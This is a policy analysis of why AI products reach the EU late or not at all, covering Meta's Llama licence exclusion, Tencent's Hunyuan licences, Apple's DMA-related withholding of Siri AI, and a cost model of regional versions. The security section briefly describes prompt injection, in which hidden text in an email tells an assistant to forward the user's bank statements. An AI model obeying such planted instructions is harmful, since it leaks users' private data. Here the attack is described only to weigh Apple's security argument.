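In December 2024, the board of European data-protection regulators issued an opinion accepting that AI developers could, depending on the facts, rely on their "legitimate interest" to train models on personal data without consent. The opinion gave Meta much of the clarity it had asked for.

Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, more than a year after the American launch. It blamed the delay on Europe's "complex regulatory system" in a statement carried by The Sun Malaysia's *Meta to launch generative AI assistant in the EU*. The Decoder reports that the launch covered 41 European countries, and that the assistant couldn't create images or answer questions about them. Meta stressed that it hadn't trained the text model on EU users' data, so it launched in Europe without the data it had described as key to a good European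 product.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and again excluded the EU. The model card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, lists public Instagram and Facebook posts among the training data. Meta's plan to train on European users' posts was still on hold, so these posts presumably came from users elsewhere, though they could easily include photos of people from the EU.

That same month, Meta announced that it would resume the European plan. In May, the Irish regulator reported that Meta had improved its notices and objection form, and did not stop the plan. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction, finding on a preliminary view that the plan broke neither the GDPR nor the DMA. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts at the end of May.

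If Meta had excluded the EU only because it was uncertain about training, it could have dropped the exclusion soon afterwards. But its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a help page that now also lists models from 2026, still sets out the EU restriction for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. This is some evidence of a motive other than caution, but it isn't conclusive. Meta may have seen little point in revising the terms of ageing models, and the regulator's answer concerned new training rather than what Meta had already done.

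The AI Act became the main subject of Meta's complaints in July 2025, when Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. PPC Land quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and predicted that the code would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. Refusing to sign didn't withdraw any model from Europe or exempt Meta from the Act, since a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way.

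### Whom the Llama clause excludes

Meta wrote the exclusion into the acceptable-use policy that forms part of the Llama licence. The licence, reproduced in Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, grants "worldwide" rights to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, but for multimodal models the policy denies those rights to people "domiciled in" the EU and to companies with their "principal place of business" there. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the clause. A company based in Munich therefore has no permission even to run the model on its own computers.

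The licence's "worldwide" grant is compatible with its EU clause. "Worldwide" describes where a licensee may use the model, and the EU clause describes who can be a licensee. A Toronto company may therefore use Llama 4 in Paris, but a company based in Paris may not use it, even in Toronto. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* cites both passages as proof that Llama 4 isn't open source. That conclusion is right, because an open-source licence can't exclude people based on where they live.

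The effect of the clause grew over time. When Llama 3.2 appeared in September 2024, the clause barred Europeans from using its two vision models but not its small text models. Llama 3.3 was a text model but came with the same clause, so ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether Europeans could use it. Meta's account replied that the restriction applied only to multimodal models. But the Llama 4 models were all multimodal, so the clause covered the whole release.

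There is a large exception. The clause doesn't apply to end users of a product that contains the model, so a patient in Lyon may use a medical app built on Llama 4. Meta's FAQ explains how far this goes:

- A company based outside the EU may sell such products to Europeans, and its developers in an EU office may help to build them.
- An employee who lives in the EU may use the model for a non-EU employer, but not for a hobby project in the evening.
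- A non-EU subsidiary of an EU company may use the model, as long as the parent takes no part in the development or distribution.

A software company in Boston can therefore have its Dublin engineers adapt Llama 4 and sell the result to hospitals in Lyon, while a start-up in Lyon can't use the same model to build a competing product. The restriction is narrower than Axios expected in July 2024, when it reported that Meta's decision could also keep foreign companies' Llama products out of Europe.

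The clause is a poor fit for the GDPR. It excludes only the EU, but the GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and noyb had filed one of its complaints in Norway. The licence makes Meta's Irish company the licensor for the whole European Economic Area and Switzerland, so Meta's lawyers clearly had the wider area in mind when they drafted it. Europeans' photos can still end up in the model through the Boston company's product.

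The licence restriction wouldn't help Meta much under the AI Act either. Meta lets foreign companies bring the models to Europe inside their products, so it hasn't excluded the Union market as the Commission's guidelines require, and it would probably remain the models' provider.

The clause does keep Meta from licensing its multimodal models directly to European developers. Lawyers may have written it as a quick compromise to reduce legal risk in Europe without upsetting customers elsewhere. It would also suit Meta if the company wanted European businesses to complain to their governments, because those businesses bear nearly all of the burden.

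### Who obeys the licence when anyone can copy the files?

Meta backed up the Llama 3.2 licence with a technical block on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the notice Europeans saw there, which said Meta's account had "disallowed access to this model in the EU".

The block and the licence exclude different people, because the block depends on where the download takes place and the licence depends on where the person or company is based. The Boston company's engineer in Dublin has permission to use Llama 3.2's vision models but can't download them from Meta's page, so a colleague in Boston would have to send her the files. A Parisian on holiday in New York can download them there but has no permission to use them.

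Neither measure stops copying, so Meta could keep Europeans off its own servers but couldn't control files that other people shared. The code example in Hugging Face's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision Instruct* loads a vision model from the account of a user called mylesgoose rather than Meta's, and a block on Meta's pages wouldn't necessarily extend to another user's. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, lists Meta's API as unavailable in the EU but Llama 4 as available through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

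Someone in the EU who runs one of these copies is taking a legal risk of uncertain size. Without a licence, the user may be infringing copyright. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since it normally requires a human author and a computer calculates the weights during training. Meta could instead sue for breach of contract, because its agreement treats anyone who uses the files as having accepted the terms. A court might doubt that a student in Kraków agreed to terms she never saw. The agreement also sends all disputes to the courts of California, so Meta would have to win there and then ask a Polish court to enforce the judgment, which would be expensive for a case against one user.

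Companies have much more reason to obey. A start-up that builds its product on an unlicensed model has to explain this to investors, large customers and anyone who wants to buy the business. Universities are somewhere in between. An exemption from the AI Act doesn't give their researchers Meta's permission to use a model. In the online discussion *Can Llama3.2 Vision be used by researchers in europe?*, one user suggests that researchers are safe because the Act exempts most research, but another correctly replies that the licence itself denies the rights.

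The clause therefore works best against European businesses that might have built on Llama, and hardly at all against a determined hobbyist. Its weakness against hobbyists would be a serious failure if Meta had wanted to prevent European use because it thought the models were dangerous or unlawful there, but it matters much less if Meta only wanted to avoid having European business customers for them.

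### Tencent excludes places instead of people

The Chinese internet company Tencent goes further in the licences for its Hunyuan models. Tencent (2025) opens the licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a model that makes 3D objects, with a warning in capital letters that the agreement "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". The same sentence appears in the licences for the video generator HunyuanVideo, from December 2024, and Hunyuan Image 3.0, from September 2025. The HunyuanVideo licence also forbids using or displaying the model's outputs in the excluded places.

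Because Tencent's test depends on place and Meta's on the licensee's home, the two licences often give opposite answers.

| Planned use | Llama 4 | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|
| A Lyon company builds a product with the model in Lyon | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A Boston company's engineers adapt the model in Dublin | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A Boston company sells a product containing the model in Lyon | Allowed | Not allowed |
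| A Lyon company runs the model in Oregon for American customers | Not allowed | Probably allowed |
| A Parisian runs the model on a laptop during a holiday in New York | Not allowed | Allowed |

Tencent's licence is closer to output-based jurisdiction. If an advertising agency in Singapore makes a clip with HunyuanVideo and shows it to viewers in Spain, the agency breaches the licence and may also come under the AI Act. Tencent would therefore have a much better argument than Meta that it had clearly excluded the EU.

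Ordinary users find the terms hard to apply. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for image and video tools, Arunderan asks whether someone in the EU may make videos with the model, post them on YouTube and use them commercially. The licence allows none of these. Even a user in Singapore would have trouble posting on YouTube, because a public video is normally visible in the EU and South Korea too. Yet Tencent also distributes Hunyuan models through Hugging Face, a global website. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page lists the weights of Hunyuan-7B, a text model from July 2025, as available there.

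It isn't clear which law Tencent wanted to avoid. Of the three places it excluded, only the EU had adopted a general AI law by the date of the HunyuanVideo licence in December 2024. South Korea's parliament passed one later that month, and the UK has none. All three have strict data-protection laws, but so does Brazil, which Tencent didn't exclude. The Hunyuan licences are good evidence that a developer can exclude a region on paper, but they give little reason to think Tencent did so because of the AI Act.

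### Meta's 2026 models in Europe

Meta dropped the EU exclusion for at least one multimodal model in 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 10 August under the Apache 2.0 licence. This standard open-source licence has no regional exclusions, so it gives the start-up in Lyon the same rights as the company in Boston.

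The release came in August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers under the AI Act. This timing suggests that fear of the Act was not the reason for Meta's earlier exclusions. However, Glimmer is a fairly small model, and an open-source licence can exempt a model's provider from some of the Act's paperwork, so Meta was risking less than it would with its best model.

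Muse Spark Open, a multimodal model with 816 billion parameters, is a better test. Meta released its weights in October under its own Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" and doesn't mention a regional exclusion. It lists Nebius, which has its headquarters in Amsterdam, among the companies offering the model. Nebius probably couldn't do that under Llama 4's terms without a separate agreement. This suggests that European companies can use the model, but a company in Munich should read the full licence first, because Meta put the Llama exclusion in a policy that many users never open.

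Meta can control access to its Muse agent much more tightly because the agent runs on Meta's servers. Europeans got Muse three months after Americans. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) reports that users decide separately what Muse may read in a connected account and whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models. These controls probably don't explain the delay, since Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) had already promised Americans control over what Muse could access and a way to opt out of training.

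Muse's use of data from Meta's other services is a more plausible difficulty. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) advertises that the agent can find clothes from a user's saved Instagram videos. The GDPR regulates this use of personal data, and the DMA restricts large platforms from combining data across their services without consent. But the DMA doesn't apply in Britain, and British users also had to wait, getting Muse only about two weeks before EU users. The DMA therefore probably explains at most the last two weeks of the EU delay.

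## Why did Apple keep AI features off European iPhones?

Apple has held back AI features from iPhones in the EU three times since 2024, and each time it blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms are so large that other businesses can hardly avoid them, and its duties apply only to platforms the European Commission has designated. The Commission designated the iPhone's operating system, iOS, in September 2023 and the iPad's, iPadOS, in April 2024.

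The DMA applies when a gatekeeper offers its platform to people in the Union, wherever the company is based. The law doesn't depend on where people use an AI system's output, so an email that Siri drafts on a phone in Ohio and sends to Berlin raises no issue under it.

### The duty to open the iPhone to rivals

Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the same hardware and software features of its operating system that its own services and devices use. If Apple's payment app can use the iPhone's contactless chip, for example, a bank's payment app must be able to use it too. The gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of its system, but it must justify them as strictly necessary and proportionate. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $40 billion for Apple, or 20% for repeat offenders.

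A contactless chip has one main purpose, whereas an assistant uses nearly everything on the phone. Suppose a woman in Antwerp asks Siri AI, Apple's newest assistant, when her mother's train arrives, and tells it to text the answer to her brother. The assistant has to find the booking in her email, look up the train, work out who her brother is and send a message through another app. It can do this because it indexes her communications and other data, as Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, explained in an interview quoted in *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

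To compete with Siri on equal terms, ChatGPT would need a comparable way to search the user's emails and messages, and the ability to act in other apps. It would probably also need to start as quickly as Siri does, with a button press or a spoken phrase. So whenever Apple gives Siri a new ability, it may have to give companies it doesn't control the same ability at the same time.

### Apple Intelligence: five months

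Apple Intelligence includes features that summarise emails, rewrite text and make custom emojis. Apple presented it on 10 June 2024 and said on 21 June that it didn't expect to bring it to EU users that year. DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) quotes Apple's explanation that the Digital Markets Act's interoperability requirements "could force us to compromise the integrity of our products". Apple also held back iPhone Mirroring, which lets people see and control their iPhone from a Mac.

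Fortune (2024) suspected that Apple was trying to gain leverage over the Commission. It mistakenly thought the DMA's interoperability rules focused on messaging, so it saw no link between them and a smarter Siri. The DMA's rule on messaging apps is separate from Article 6(7), which covers operating systems. Fortune argued more convincingly that EU countries were unlikely to get Apple Intelligence in 2024 anyway, because it would work only in US English at first.

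Language explains only part of the delay. When Apple released the first features in the US on 28 October 2024, people in the EU could use them in US English on a Mac but not on an iPhone. Apple announced the same day that EU iPhones would get them the following April. It released them there with iOS 18.4 on 31 March 2025, 154 days after the US release.

The law had not become easier for Apple in the meantime, since on 19 March the Commission had specified in more detail how Apple must open iOS to other companies' headphones, watches and similar devices. But iOS 18.4 added French, German, Italian and Spanish, which made the features much more useful in Europe. Apple had also postponed the most ambitious part of Apple Intelligence in all markets. This was a version of Siri that could draw on personal information and act across apps, and it would have raised the hardest questions under Article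 6(7). A tool that rewrites a paragraph needs little access to the rest of the phone, so the features Apple launched in the EU were probably less of a problem under the DMA than the full set it had announced.

### Live Translation: three months

Live Translation with AirPods translates what someone is saying and plays the translation through Apple's earphones. Apple released it on 15 September 2025, but not for people who were in the EU and had an Apple account registered there. An American tourist in Madrid could therefore still use it. The feature supported French, German and Spanish at launch, so missing languages can't explain the delay.

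A translation feature comes under the DMA because it connects an iPhone to an accessory. Companies such as Sony and Bose would want their headphones to work with the iPhone in the same way. In a late September statement on the DMA's effects on its EU users, Apple said it was doing extra engineering so that opening the feature to other devices wouldn't expose private conversations to other companies.

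Live Translation reached the EU with iOS 26.2 on 12 December 2025, 88 days after its launch elsewhere, and Apple again attributed the delay to the work needed to comply with the DMA. The law hadn't changed since September, so the engineering most likely had. Apple could still have avoided the gap by starting this work earlier or by releasing the feature everywhere in December.

### Siri AI: no date

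Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 as an entirely new version of its assistant, with an app for past conversations, new writing tools and a mode in the iPhone's camera. The same day, Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that EU iPhones and iPads wouldn't get Siri AI with that autumn's software and that it had no timeline for them. Developers in the EU can't test it on those devices either, so a Stockholm company can't check how its own iPhone app works with the assistant.

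Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary that would let other companies' assistants use the same features as Siri AI without direct access to the phone. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that the proposal would have protected privacy by limiting the data that assistants could access. If those limits applied to rivals but not to Siri, rivals would still have been at a disadvantage after the 18 months. Apple hasn't published the design, so outsiders can't check whether the limits would have applied to Siri.

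The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that Apple alone was responsible for the decision, since the DMA didn't stop it from launching anything new, as reported in ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, which was "not an option" because only Siri AI "would have an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users". He called EU law "non-negotiable" and compared granting an exemption to a police officer exempting a driver from the speed limit.

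Apple and the Commission seem to be describing the same plan. During Apple's "gradual" rollout, Siri AI would have been on the market while its rivals had only part of its access, or none. It's reasonable to call that an exemption, and the head start could have been valuable, since people may not want to switch once an assistant has adapted to their habits. But Regnier's statement that nothing in the DMA prohibits new products is true only in a narrow sense. Although the DMA doesn't ban Siri AI, Apple would risk a fine if it launched the assistant without opening the same functions to others, and it hadn't built what it considered a safe way to do that.

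Apple and the Commission do disagree about the negotiations. *Apple wants Europe to blink* (Hart, 2026) quotes another Commission spokesman, Ricardo Cardoso, as saying that Apple "did not develop proposals for DMA compliant interoperability solutions". Joswiak answered that the Commission had never "meaningfully engaged" with the proposals Apple did make. Apple says regulators had known its plans for about six months. Friso Bostoen, a professor of competition law at Tilburg University, asked why Apple needed as long as 18 months when it could have foreseen the duty and built access for rivals alongside Siri AI. The three months that Live Translation took are a poor guide, because opening an assistant is a far bigger job than opening one earphone function.

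### How good is the security argument?

Apple says security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. One way is to hide instructions in something the assistant reads. A fraudster might send an email with a line of invisible text telling the assistant to forward the user's bank statements. A chatbot that can't open email is safe from this trick, but an assistant that can read messages, open files and make purchases could do a lot of damage before its user noticed.

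Siri AI also reads people's email, so the argument works only if Apple protects its users better than its competitors would. *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* (Mayo, 2026) explains Apple's position that it can make sure Siri handles data privately but can't guarantee the same for other companies. This is convincing for a careless start-up, but less so for Google, whose technology Apple uses in Siri AI. Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, told Hart that Apple was making an exception to its own security rules for Siri AI to stay competitive. Bostoen accepted that forcing platforms to open up creates real risks, but noted that judges in Britain and the US had recently been sceptical of Apple's claims.

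The DMA also leaves room for safeguards. Apple could ask users for separate permission for each kind of data, or require every assistant to get confirmation before it spends money. Such measures would be easier to justify if Siri AI had to follow them too. In the longer transcript in *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, Regnier complained that Apple hadn't managed to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards. This suggests the Commission wanted safeguards too, and objected mainly to Siri AI launching before its rivals had access.

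Apple describes the Commission's demands very differently, saying it would have to give any assistant "nearly unlimited access" to a user's device, including the ability to act without the user's continuing control. If the Commission did insist on that, Apple's refusal would be much easier to defend. Neither side has published the correspondence that would show whether it did.

### The same assistant on a European Mac

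Apple offers Siri AI to the same Europeans on two of its other devices, the Mac and the Vision Pro headset.

| Device | Has the Commission designated its operating system? | Siri AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Yes | Withheld |
| iPad | Yes | Withheld |
| Mac | No | Available |
| Vision Pro | No | Available |
| Apple Watch | No | Withheld, because it needs an iPhone with Siri AI |

The AI Act and the GDPR apply to both Macs and iPhones in the EU, and the assistant may handle the user's emails and photos on either device. Neither law can therefore explain by itself why Apple launched Siri AI on the Mac but not the iPhone. The DMA can, because its interoperability duty covers only the iPhone and iPad. The Apple Watch also fits this explanation, since it lacks Siri AI only because it depends on the iPhone.

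The iPad makes it less likely that Apple was trying Siri AI on the Mac first because it was nervous about privacy law. Such caution could explain excluding the iPhone, since a phone goes everywhere with its owner and far more people have an iPhone than a Mac. But an iPad Pro can have the same chip as a MacBook and do much of the same work, and Apple withheld Siri AI from it too. Apple's statement also lists only the 27 EU member states, which counts against the GDPR as the cause, as the borders of the exclusion did with Meta's Llama licence.

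The comparison identifies the law behind Apple's decision but not Apple's motive. Jan Penfrat of the campaign network European Digital Rights calls the decision a lobbying tactic, which Joswiak denies. Apple could be withholding Siri AI only where the DMA applies either out of caution or to apply pressure.

The Mac launch also weakens Apple's security argument somewhat. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* notes that the Mac is relatively unrestricted and already runs other companies' AI apps. Apple evidently accepts some risk from those apps on computers that often hold the same messages and photos as an iPhone. Apple can partly answer this objection, because no comparable duty requires it to give Mac apps the index and controls it built for Siri. The Mac therefore doesn't show that Apple could safely give rival assistants everything Siri has.

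The Commission has also designated Android, and Google offers its Gemini assistant on Android phones in the EU, though without certain extras, according to mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026). The German site argues that Apple could have launched a reduced Siri AI in the same way. This comparison is rougher because Android was already more open and let people replace the default assistant.

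Europeans can still install Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude on an iPhone. Apple has withheld the connection between a model and the rest of the phone. That is a real loss for the woman in Antwerp, but it is poor evidence that the DMA, let alone the AI Act, keeps frontier models themselves out of Europe.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, and Tim Cook, Apple's outgoing chief executive, held a video call on 30 June, but neither side said what, if anything, they had agreed (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). They discussed how Apple could launch the new Siri without being fined, according to a Financial Times article quoted by Gruber (2026).

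Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September without Siri AI for EU iPhones. The assistant was available only in English at first. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that Apple planned to add those five languages in October, and Apple announced an expansion on 26 October. The missing languages don't explain the EU exclusion, because even English speakers in Dublin couldn't use Siri AI on an iPhone.

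By October, Apple had also left the EU out of the launch of its new HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker. *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026) connects this with the absence of Siri AI. In June Apple had accused regulators of refusing to engage constructively, but in October it said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward.

By mid-November, Apple had still not announced a launch of Siri AI on iPhones in the EU. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) reports that Bloomberg expected no launch before 2027 and thought the wait could be much longer. On 2 November, mobiFlip relayed a journalist's report of hearing at an Apple event that the outlook was better than the company's public wording suggested. mobiFlip itself guessed spring 2027, when it expected Siri AI to leave its test phase. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, thought Apple wouldn't want to wait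 too long to sell Europeans phones with the new Siri.

A spring launch would come well before the end of Apple's original 18-month rollout, which would have finished in December 2027 if it had begun in June 2026. Apple might have built the access for rivals faster than it said it could, or it might offer Europeans a version of Siri AI with fewer capabilities. The Commission might also accept a gradual rollout like the one it refused in June, in which case Apple would have won that concession by withholding the product.

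## When do developers build a regional version instead of withholding?

Apple has kept Siri AI off European iPhones, but for China it has prepared a separate version of Apple Intelligence that uses models from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. A regional version makes sense only if the market is large enough to cover the cost of building and maintaining it, and if the law regulates something that can differ between versions.

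### Four choices

A developer facing a demanding foreign law can comply with it everywhere, build a regional version, withhold the product, or offer the usual product and risk a penalty. The table gives a rough formula for each choice's annual value, with results for two invented markets.

| Choice | Formula | Local profit of €200 million | Local profit of €20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | P − C − L | €70 million | −€110 million |
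| Build a regional version | P − C − V | €110 million | −€70 million |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer the usual product | P − q × F | €50 million | −€130 million |

*P* is the product's local profit before the costs below, and *C* is the cost of meeting the local law. *L* is the profit the developer loses in other countries if it sells the compliant product there too. *V* is the extra cost of a separate version. *q* is the chance of a fine in a given year, and *F* is the size of the fine.

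The developer in this example has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion. Compliance costs it €30 million, and a separate version costs €60 million. It would lose €100 million abroad if it sold the compliant product everywhere. If it ignores the law, it has a 10% chance of being fined €1.5 billion, or 3% of its turnover.

The regional version is the best choice in the larger market, but in the smaller one every choice except withholding loses money. The expected fine is €150 million in both markets because it depends on worldwide turnover rather than local sales. Even if the chance of a fine were 2%, the expected fine would be €30 million, more than the smaller market's whole profit.

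*P* should include only the profit the product adds. Apple sells iPhones in the EU with or without Siri AI, so *P* for Siri AI is the profit from any extra phones and services it helps to sell. A DMA fine would still depend on Apple's entire turnover. This helps explain why a company might withhold one feature from a market it would never leave.

Assigning withholding a value of zero is a simplification. A developer that stays away may lose customers to a rival for years, or it may gain if its absence helps change the law. It may also save money by waiting. In August 2026, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that EU lawmakers were still negotiating proposed amendments to the GDPR. A developer that expects those amendments to make compliance cheaper has a reason to delay building a European version.

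### How large the fines can be

Article 99 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets the Act's highest fines for prohibited practices. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* sets a lower maximum and covers only intentional or negligent violations. Where the table gives both a percentage and an amount, the higher applies. The last column shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to offset a €20 million local profit.

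| Law | Maximum fine | With a turnover of €50 billion | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited practices | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million | €3.5 billion | 0.6% |
| AI Act, general-purpose models and transparency | 3% or €15 million | €1.5 billion | 1.3% |
| GDPR | 4% or €20 million | €2 billion | 1% |
| DMA | 10% | €5 billion | 0.4% |
| DMA, repeat offenders | 20% | €10 billion | 0.2% |

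The fixed amounts matter most to small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million that offers a general-purpose model could in principle be fined €15 million.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*). The GDPR allows €20 million even for a company with hardly any turnover. If the developer in the example expected a €15 million fine, a 10% chance of it would cost only €1.5 million a year, and ignoring the law would pay in both markets. But a regulator can also order a company to stop, which the formula doesn't count. OpenAI had to switch ChatGPT off in Italy for four weeks.

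### The Brussels effect

If a separate version costs more than the profit lost abroad (*V* is greater than *L*), a developer that stays in the EU does better by selling its EU-compliant product everywhere. EU rules can then change what people buy in Chile, even if Chile has passed no similar law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 paper and developed the idea in a 2020 book. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), who build on her work in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this the de facto effect and use "de jure effect" for cases where other governments adopt rules influenced by the EU's.

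They identify five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely:

- The EU market is large, and the companies that serve it also sell elsewhere.
- EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects.
- EU regulators can write workable rules and punish companies that break them.
- Customers keep buying when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse.
- Separate versions cost more than one product for everyone.

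The cost of separate versions depends largely on how early in development they have to diverge. Suppose EU rules require the maker of software that reads X-rays to choose its training data differently. A European version would then need its own data, training and tests, and engineers would have to fix many bugs twice. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking". By contrast, adding a notice for European users to a chatbot's page might take an afternoon.

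They studied the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no special rules for general-purpose models. They expected a de facto effect for some high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional, and expected only a very weak effect from chatbot notices. For the large models then called foundation models, they thought an effect was possible if developers couldn't comply without fundamentally changing the models.

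No systematic test of these predictions seems to exist. Predictions about high-risk systems can't be tested yet because the main duties for those systems don't start until December 2027 or later. GovAI found that about 89% of releases reached the EU on time, which suggests that developers usually stay in the market but doesn't show whether EU law changed the models Americans use.

The smaller pieces of evidence are mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung expected much of the DMA to have little effect abroad because companies could cheaply treat Europe differently. Apple has done so by withholding features in the EU that it released elsewhere. X stopped the Grok account worldwide from undressing people in photos, but restricted image generation only where such images were illegal. Tao and colleagues studied the privacy documents of 11 AI providers and found that some documents vary by jurisdiction.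 OpenAI, for example, has a separate privacy policy for Europe. They also found that providers sometimes replaced references to particular laws with broader phrases, which would make it easier to use the same text in several countries.

Evidence of a de jure effect is also hard to interpret. South Korea's parliament passed its AI law five months after the EU published its own, and both laws require some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But Siegmann and Anderljung point out that it is difficult to tell whether a government copied the EU or just responded to the same problem.

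### What a regional version can't change

A developer can meet some legal duties by changing what a user sees. Other duties concern how the developer trained the model or how dangerous it is. The table sorts the main AI Act duties that a frontier developer might face.

| Duty or ban | What the developer has to do | Does a regional version help? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Add a notice | Yes |
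| Don't offer a system that makes intimate images of people without their consent | Add a filter or remove image editing | Probably |
| Mark AI-generated content | Add a machine-readable mark to each output | Only partly, because outputs cross borders |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Describe the data behind the model | No |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Control how it collects training data | Only if it trains a second model |
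| Assess and reduce systemic risk | Test the model, add safeguards and protect the weights | Only a little |

The ban on intimate images is a good candidate for a regional version. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A developer could turn off photo editing for Europeans and leave it on for everyone else. It would still have to make sure the regional version worked, since this ban carries the 7% maximum fine.

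The duty to mark content shows a weakness of regional versions under an output-based law. A developer normally chooses which version to provide based on the user's location, but the output rule applies where someone uses the result. If the developer marked images only for users in the EU, a Toronto advertising agency would get unmarked images and might use them in a campaign in Paris. The Commission's guidelines would excuse the developer only in some cases, so marking every image would be safer. Most users would never notice a machine-readable mark, so *L* is close to zero. This duty may therefore have a stronger effect abroad than Siegmann and Anderljung expected.

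A regional version does not help with the training summary. If a developer puts a filter on its model for European users, the model was still trained on the same books and websites, which the summary must still describe. The developer could train a second model for Europe, but this would be the most expensive form of early forking. If that raised *V* in the example from €60 million to €500 million, the regional version would lose €330 million a year even in the larger market.

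That leaves complying everywhere, withholding the model or risking a fine. Publishing the summary doesn't make the model any worse, but it can expose the developer to lawsuits outside Europe, because people there can read it too. An American novelist might use it as evidence that the developer copied her books, and the cost of her lawsuit would be part of *L*. This may be one reason why, as AIAL found, no provider had named the specific websites it had crawled. Those providers stayed in the EU and risked a fine.

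A copyright policy can change the model itself. If a developer excludes from its training data websites whose owners object to AI training, its model learns nothing from those sites, whether the user is in Lyon or Chicago. This would be a Brussels effect unless the developer trained separate models for different regions.

A filter for European users can reduce some systemic risks, but the provider would still have to test the model and protect its weights from theft. The provider could avoid the systemic-risk duties by offering Europeans only a smaller model, trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It would still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and the smaller model would probably earn less because customers could get a better one from a competitor.

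### Apple Intelligence with Alibaba's models

Apple's main legal obstacle in China was the approval system for generative AI services, which applies in addition to the content rules in the Interim Measures. China also restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple needed local partners, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, named Baidu and Alibaba as the reported partners, though Alibaba has the main role in later accounts of the release.

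China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that in the Chinese version of Apple's AI, Siri can pass some questions to Alibaba's Qwen models with the user's permission. Users can also ask Qwen about objects in front of the camera, or have it write text and create images with "Compose with Qwen". Alibaba said it wouldn't train its models on these requests. The Chinese version also has many of the features that iPhones have elsewhere, such as live translation, email summaries, proofreading and a tool for removing objects from photos.

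Apple's version for China leaves out Siri AI, Apple's image generator and the newer version of its custom emojis, and it limits text generation. Apple kept tools that mostly work on material the user already has and left much of the creation of new text and images to Alibaba. This division suits a law that closely regulates generated content, because Alibaba already had to meet the same rules for its own chatbot.

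This regional version was slow to arrive. China's internet regulator registered Apple's on-device AI service in July 2026, and by mid-October the industry ministry had permitted Apple to add Alibaba's models to iPhones. On 2 December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reported that the launch was still expected that month. If it happens then, Chinese users will have waited about 26 months after the US release, compared with five months for EU iPhone users. Apple withheld the product from China in the meantime, so a developer can withhold a product first and release a regional version later.

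A local partner wouldn't solve Apple's problem in Europe. Even if Siri ran on a model from Mistral, a French developer, the DMA would require Apple to open the iPhone to rival assistants. Siri AI is missing from iPhones in both markets, but the DMA explains only its absence from the EU.

Apple can use another company's model because it mainly sells phones. OpenAI couldn't do the same with ChatGPT, because a version that ran on Qwen would no longer contain the product OpenAI wants to sell. For a frontier developer, such a partnership is closer to leaving the market than adapting to it.

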